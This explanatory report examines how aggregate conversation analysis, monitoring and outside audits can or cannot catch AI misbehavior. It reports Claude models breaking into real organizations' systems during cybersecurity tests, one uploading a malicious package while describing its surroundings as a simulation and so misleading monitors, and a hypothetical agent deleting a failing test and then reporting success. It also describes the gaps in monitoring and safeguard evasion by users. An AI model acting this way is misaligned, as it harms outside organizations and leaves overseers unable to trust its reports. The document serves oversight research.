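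Clio's safety mode may not solve the problem of investigating faulty answers from the model. It lets authorized staff open a conversation when they suspect the user of breaking the rules, but a user who receives a faulty answer may have done nothing wrong. Tamkin and colleagues say a small number of employees can access conversations for limited purposes, including enforcing Anthropic's policies and auditing its safety systems. An investigation of serious misbehavior by the model might qualify, but they give no example of one. Asking affected users to share their conversations would be a reasonable alternative if the users could tell that something had gone wrong.

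In 2026, complaints also came before the explanation. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of a month of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent. The company traced them to three product changes, including a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) that lowered an evaluation score by 3%. The changes didn't affect developers who connected to Claude directly, so Anthropic might have spotted the decline by comparing their coding tasks with similar ones in Claude Code, whereas a total for all of Claude's traffic would have diluted it.

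### Models that broke into real systems

Far more serious failures occurred in Anthropic's own tests. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

Anthropic found the first three incidents because of another company's disclosure. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began reviewing its own test transcripts two days later. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs.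 The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations by the time of its announcement, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

This review missed a fourth incident, from January. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic explains that the AI agent it had used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked some. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity.

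Clio's published studies of Claude.ai could not have found these incidents, because the test runs were not conversations with users. A similar pipeline run on the test transcripts would probably have missed them too. The four incidents involved only seven runs, so a minimum cluster size of 20 would have hidden them even if all seven had landed in one cluster. Sampling would have been a bigger obstacle, because a random sample of 250,000 from the 481 million transcripts would have had only about a 0.4% chance of including any of the seven.

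Even with the minimum turned off, as it is for Anthropic's safety enforcement, investigators would still be relying on summaries. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which a summary could reduce to "The assistant attempted a capture-the-flag exercise." That would be accurate, since the task was to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, but it would be equally accurate for thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong.

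A pipeline would have had a better chance of finding the open internet connection. In a sealed test, the answer to "What outside systems did the assistant reach?" should always be "none". The faulty setup presumably affected more runs than the seven that ended in a break-in, and even harmless visits to real websites would have shown that the environment wasn't sealed. Anthropic found other misconfigurations when it ran automated monitors over recent internal tests. Models had used some of them, but without compromising any outside system. Aggregate analysis seems better suited to finding a common weakness like this than the rare serious incident it can lead to.

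### When the model's account is wrong

A summarizer that detected the internet access might still have misjudged its importance. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning after the fact. The monitors caught the other incidents in the test but missed this one because they treated the model's description as true. A summary of the same transcript could easily repeat that description.

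Human investigators also gave Claude's explanation too much credit at first. On July 30, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Staff then reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point the model stopped. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, and that its July statement had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Counting how many models "mistook a real system for a simulation" would have repeated that error.

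These cases also show the value of checking transcripts while an agent is still working. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterward. The largest gap in monitoring was in tests run by outside partners. Anthropic has since installed a classifier for its internal tests that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a human. Human review can follow quickly. In one case from an OpenAI report, cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

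Rein, who works at METR, says recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left plenty of evidence in the models' reasoning and in system logs. Future incidents may be harder to notice if models get better at concealment. Rein argues that developers should treat transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display them as carefully as other critical security systems. An aggregate pipeline would need the same precautions, since its counts can be no more reliable than the records it processes.

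### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

In October 2026, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behavior. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

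This criticism probably applies more to Anthropic's oversight of its own agents than to Clio. The monitoring appendix in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns internal use of its models, and the report argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use. Still, the weakness that METR identified matters for any attempt to infer good behavior from a lack of detected incidents, because a low count is only weak evidence if the monitor would miss much of the misbehavior it is meant to detect.

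Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they were judging the company's description of its monitoring and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. METR's separate investigation of the four break-ins should be able to go deeper because Anthropic is giving METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and allowing employees to share confidential information. That agreement initially runs for eight weeks.

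## Which conversations are covered and who can check the results

METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts is unusual. Most outsiders can learn how deployed models behave only from studies that developers publish, and most of those studies use consumer chats.

### Mostly consumer plans

OpenAI's large 2025 study of ChatGPT covered only the Free, Plus and Pro plans. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, it excluded the Business, Enterprise and Education plans and the API, the interface that lets other software connect directly to a model. It also excluded logged-out users, users under 18, users who had opted out of training, and deleted or banned accounts. Excluding banned accounts probably lowers any estimate of misuse, and excluding minors removes some of the people a bad answer could hurt most.

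Anthropic's studies cover different sets of conversations. Anthropic says its figures on emotional support are for the Free and Pro plans, while its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also covers API traffic. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is about Claude Code.

| Study | Traffic covered | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (2025) | Claude.ai, Free and Pro plans | Business plans and the API |
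| *Who's in Charge?* (2026) | Claude.ai | The API |
| Personal guidance (2026) | Claude.ai | The API |
| Economic Index (March 2026) | Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API | Claude models accessed through other companies' clouds |
| Agentic coding (June 2026) | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Claude Code running without a person in the conversation |
| Pilot studies by Stanford and Oxford (2026) | Claude.ai, Free, Pro and Max plans | Team and Enterprise plans and the API |
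| Pilot study by METR (2026) | Claude Code, same plans, only users who let Anthropic train on their data | Team and Enterprise plans, the API, and users who had not opted in |

A larger sample can't make up for conversations that a study leaves out. Suppose 60% of a model's conversations are with consumers and 40% are with businesses, and the model misleads people in one in 1,000 consumer conversations and one in 100 business conversations. The overall rate is 0.46%, but a study of only consumer conversations would report 0.1%, whether it sampled 250,000 of them or 250 million.

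Business traffic can be studied. Microsoft used the same general approach to analyze 5.5 million workplace sessions, but it classified what people were working on rather than how well the assistant behaved.

### Agents inside companies

The missing traffic matters most for agents. An agent that a company has connected to its own systems might change a customer's record or release faulty software directly, whereas a bad answer to a consumer usually does no harm unless the consumer acts on it. Much of this agent work runs through business plans and the API.

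The economic reports that include API data don't fill this gap. They measure which tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic explains that Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's analysis labels as separate tasks. If an agent deleted a failing test in one call and reported in another that all tests had passed, each record could look harmless on its own.

The study of agentic coding covers about 400,000 whole sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. The study also checked Claude's labels against technical records that Claude Code collects automatically. Those records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or changing code.

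This check is useful because nobody has to read a private conversation to make it, but it only shows whether code changed. It is harder to check whether the agent told the truth about its work, and the study's measures of success come closer to that. For "verified success", Claude had to judge that the user had achieved their goal and find at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passing test suite, a matching code commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89% of the time. Many of the sessions in the 55% gap succeeded only partly or left no hard evidence either way, so the gap doesn't mean that Claude exaggerated in those sessions. It does show how often a judgment about an agent's work depends on a model's reading of the transcript.

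Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it acknowledges is a substantial share of activity. No user is present in those sessions to notice a false report or object to an unwanted action.

### Safeguards that leave the data with the customer

Some business customers have had zero data retention arrangements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts and replies. Aggregate analysis needs stored conversations, so a later study can't include theirs.

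Anthropic restricted zero data retention when it released Claude Fable 5, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. From June 9, 2026, it required 30 days of retention for that model, even for organizations that otherwise had zero retention. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their data. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept.

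*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic offered in September 2026. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of it for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Warnings go straight to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to review anything. Anthropic planned a phased rollout that autumn and, in the meantime, restored zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 for eligible customers.

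The change has mixed value for safety research. Records that would otherwise have disappeared will exist for a while, which makes it possible to reconstruct what an agent did. But Anthropic doesn't mention using them for research, and the warnings it lists concern misuse, even though it cites models misbehaving on their own as one reason for the system.

Splitting the evidence among customers could also hide a rare fault. Suppose 200 companies each run 5,000 agent sessions a week, and the agent conceals a failed step in one session out of 20,000. Of the roughly 50 cases in a week, around 156 companies would see none, 39 would see one, and only five would see two or more. Even if every case triggered a warning, most of the affected companies would see only an isolated oddity. Pooled across companies, the 50 cases would exceed a minimum cluster size of 20.

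Companies could solve this by reporting only counts to Anthropic, perhaps with noise added for differential privacy. OpenAI's comparable system seems closer to that. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing the prompts or replies. In August, OpenAI was testing it with early customers to find patterns of misuse. A similar signal for faults in the model would be at least as valuable, since the developer is the one who can fix them.

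### Outside researchers get to ask the questions

Company control over data is a problem even for the traffic that studies cover. In an August 2026 MIT Technology Review article by Eileen Guo, Anka Reuel complained that nobody can independently corroborate the companies' figures. Researchers told Guo that the companies release only the data they want others to see.

Anthropic's pilot program, which it announced the same month, is a partial answer. It began in February 2026 with three groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic collected the data for them, and they analyzed the results themselves.

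Each group proposed research questions and a set of facets. Anthropic's staff helped adapt these to run in Anthropic Insights, then tested them on WildChat. After a final chance for changes and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each study on its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR's time window included a model release so that METR could compare usage before and after.

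Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before passing on the results. The researchers had about 60 days to analyze them, after which Anthropic checked their drafts and asked for some corrections to how they described its tool. Under the agreements, Anthropic could object on four grounds:

- user privacy
- information that could help people break its rules
- its own confidential information
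- the accuracy of the research

The groups could otherwise publish whatever they found, including results inconvenient for the company. Anthropic also publicly released the aggregate data in the same form the researchers had received it.

### What the three groups found

Only Stanford appears to have published a full account by early December 2026. The results from Oxford and METR are preliminary and come from Anthropic's August summary.

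In a Stanford study of how people work with Claude, Shao and colleagues found that people directed the work in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked with little or no human input in 18%. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5. People usually reworked what Claude gave them. They did so most often for consequential tasks, in 60% of conversations, but the share fell to 52% for high-stakes tasks, where more people only asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that this could mean weaker human oversight where mistakes do the most harm.

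About half the conversations contained friction. The user was the source in 19.4% of these cases and Claude in 38.6%, while in the other 42.0% a vague request and a misreading by Claude made each other worse. Users tried to fix the problem 78.7% of the time. Correcting a factual error by Claude led to a productive outcome in 76.8% of cases.

The study's closest measure of model misbehavior is its figure for hallucination, meaning false or made-up statements. Hallucination was the source of friction in 8.3% of the conversations with friction, or about 10,300 conversations, which is roughly one in 24 of the whole sample. This isn't a rate of false statements, because a falsehood that the user believed might cause no visible friction. The figure also comes from an open-ended facet, whose cluster sizes are an unreliable measure of how common something is.

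In Oxford's early results on users' feelings, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to push back when it refused or disagreed, and to engage more intellectually when it behaved eccentrically. These links don't show which side influenced the other, since a cheerful user may well draw a warmer reply. Oxford also found that states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment occurred together in much the same patterns as in a separate study of everyday internet browsing.

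METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. Its early results suggest that newer models deliver a significant speedup over older ones. The method relies on Claude's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI, so METR compared those guesses with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation. That is enough for ranking tasks by length, but Claude could still be overestimating every task by half, which would inflate the estimated time saved.

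### Checking the 56%

The Stanford results show how much outsiders can catch when a study is public. Anthropic summarized the main finding as people delegating consequential tasks in "over half of Claude conversations." The paper's figure is 56%, but that excludes the 34% of conversations without a task whose stakes Claude could assess. Across all conversations, the figure is about 37%.

The paper's own abstract has a similar problem. It reports that the AI actively teaches in 67% of conversations, but this is the share of the 175,000 conversations that passed the screener for learning. The share of the whole sample is 47%.

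Readers can correct both numbers because the counts are public, but they can't check whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly. Shao and colleagues couldn't either, and they list this among their limitations. Their check on WildChat covered only ten conversations per facet, and agreement with Claude's labels rose from 56% to 100% as they revised the prompts. Even on new conversations, ten correct labels out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of only 74%, and the evidence here is weaker because they used the same conversations to revise the prompts.

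### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic altered or removed a small part of each group's open-ended results.

| Group | Share of clusters affected | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The affected clusters were larger than most, and in the Stanford data they held more than twice as many conversations as the average cluster. Oxford's percentages also leave out the misleading facet that Anthropic removed entirely.

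Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards rather than what they had attempted. It gave the researchers a brief reason each time it withheld one. The rule is reasonable because a description of a working method could help others copy it. But it also limits research on model behavior, because a successful evasion is a case of the model failing to do what its developer intended.

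Some general descriptions did get through, including a Stanford cluster that describes users pressing Claude to drop a refusal by claiming urgency or authority or by appealing to emotion.

The two accounts of these removals don't quite match. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they didn't comply with its usage policies, which suggests that the remaining data contains no misuse. Anthropic's version is more convincing. The Stanford results still include some friction attributed to adversarial users, and the tallies cover 249,834 conversations, whereas removing 4.28% of a sample of 250,000 would have left about 239,300. So the redactions probably affected the cluster descriptions but not the tallies.

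### How much independence this bought

The outside researchers chose their questions and drew their own conclusions, which is an improvement over reports in which the company does both. Anthropic believes no outside group had previously run a public, independent study on an AI company's usage data, and says its partners pursued research it wouldn't have thought to design.

Anthropic still controlled everything before the analysis. Outsiders couldn't read the original conversations, draw their own sample, or run the tool again with a different question or another developer's model. Anthropic also chose groups it already had a relationship with. That makes sense for a first attempt, when things are likely to go wrong, but it doesn't show that a hostile critic would get the same access. Anthropic has since invited other researchers to express interest, while warning that the pilot was slow and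 took a lot of staff time.

None of this suggests that Anthropic manipulated the results, but an outsider couldn't tell if the sampling contained an honest mistake. One modest improvement would be to have an outside auditor draw the random sample and confirm that the published totals came from it, which wouldn't require reading any chats.

Reviewers with deeper access may be unable to publish much of what they see. METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using much more sensitive evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help rival developers. The agreement let METR disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings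 depended on them.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets. The pilot avoided most of the conflict over publication by giving the researchers only aggregates. This was much less information, but they could publish nearly all of it.

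### Public, donated and rebuilt alternatives

Researchers who want to read raw conversations have to get them from other sources. According to Guo, Reuel co-leads one effort to collect them, the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyzes real AI conversations.

**Public datasets** let anyone repeat an analysis or challenge a label. WildChat is the best known, and SWE-chat, which Anthropic used to illustrate its ratings of users' expertise, covers coding agents. But WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot in exchange for their chats, so someone with a confidential contract or an embarrassing illness had good reason not to use it. Its data also ends in July 2025, so it can't show how newer models behave.

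Donated conversations can be more recent, and they can be much richer because researchers can ask the donors what happened next. METR used this approach before the pilot, in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A model judged 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January 2026, and the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. Seven people at an organization that evaluates AI are not typical users, but METR could look at any transcript that seemed wrong and ask its author about it. In the pilot, METR had about 47 times as many conversations but couldn't look at the transcripts or question the people who produced them.

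Larger collections of donated chats are biased too. In *Who's in Charge?*, chats that users had shared by rating a reply were about three times as likely as ordinary ones to pass the screener. People often share a conversation because something in it pleased or annoyed them. The rate of misbehavior in donated chats could therefore be several times the rate in all chats, or lower than it if donors hold back the conversations they regret.

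Other researchers have rebuilt Clio, and anyone with a copy can change the model, the wording of a facet or the number of clusters and see how much the results differ. This tests the method but provides no evidence about Claude's users, because the copy doesn't include their conversations.

Companies that keep their own agents' records could supply some of the evidence. A bank with logs under Anthropic's new safeguards could, if its contracts and privacy rules allowed it, use a copy of Clio to check whether its agents had claimed work they hadn't done. Its staff could then open the suspicious sessions and compare each claim with the bank's own systems, which neither the pilot's researchers nor a user of WildChat can do. The companies willing to publish their results would probably be those with the fewest failures, so their average would be a poor estimate for agents in general. But even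 one well-documented failure would give Anthropic a specific pattern to look for in other customers' traffic.
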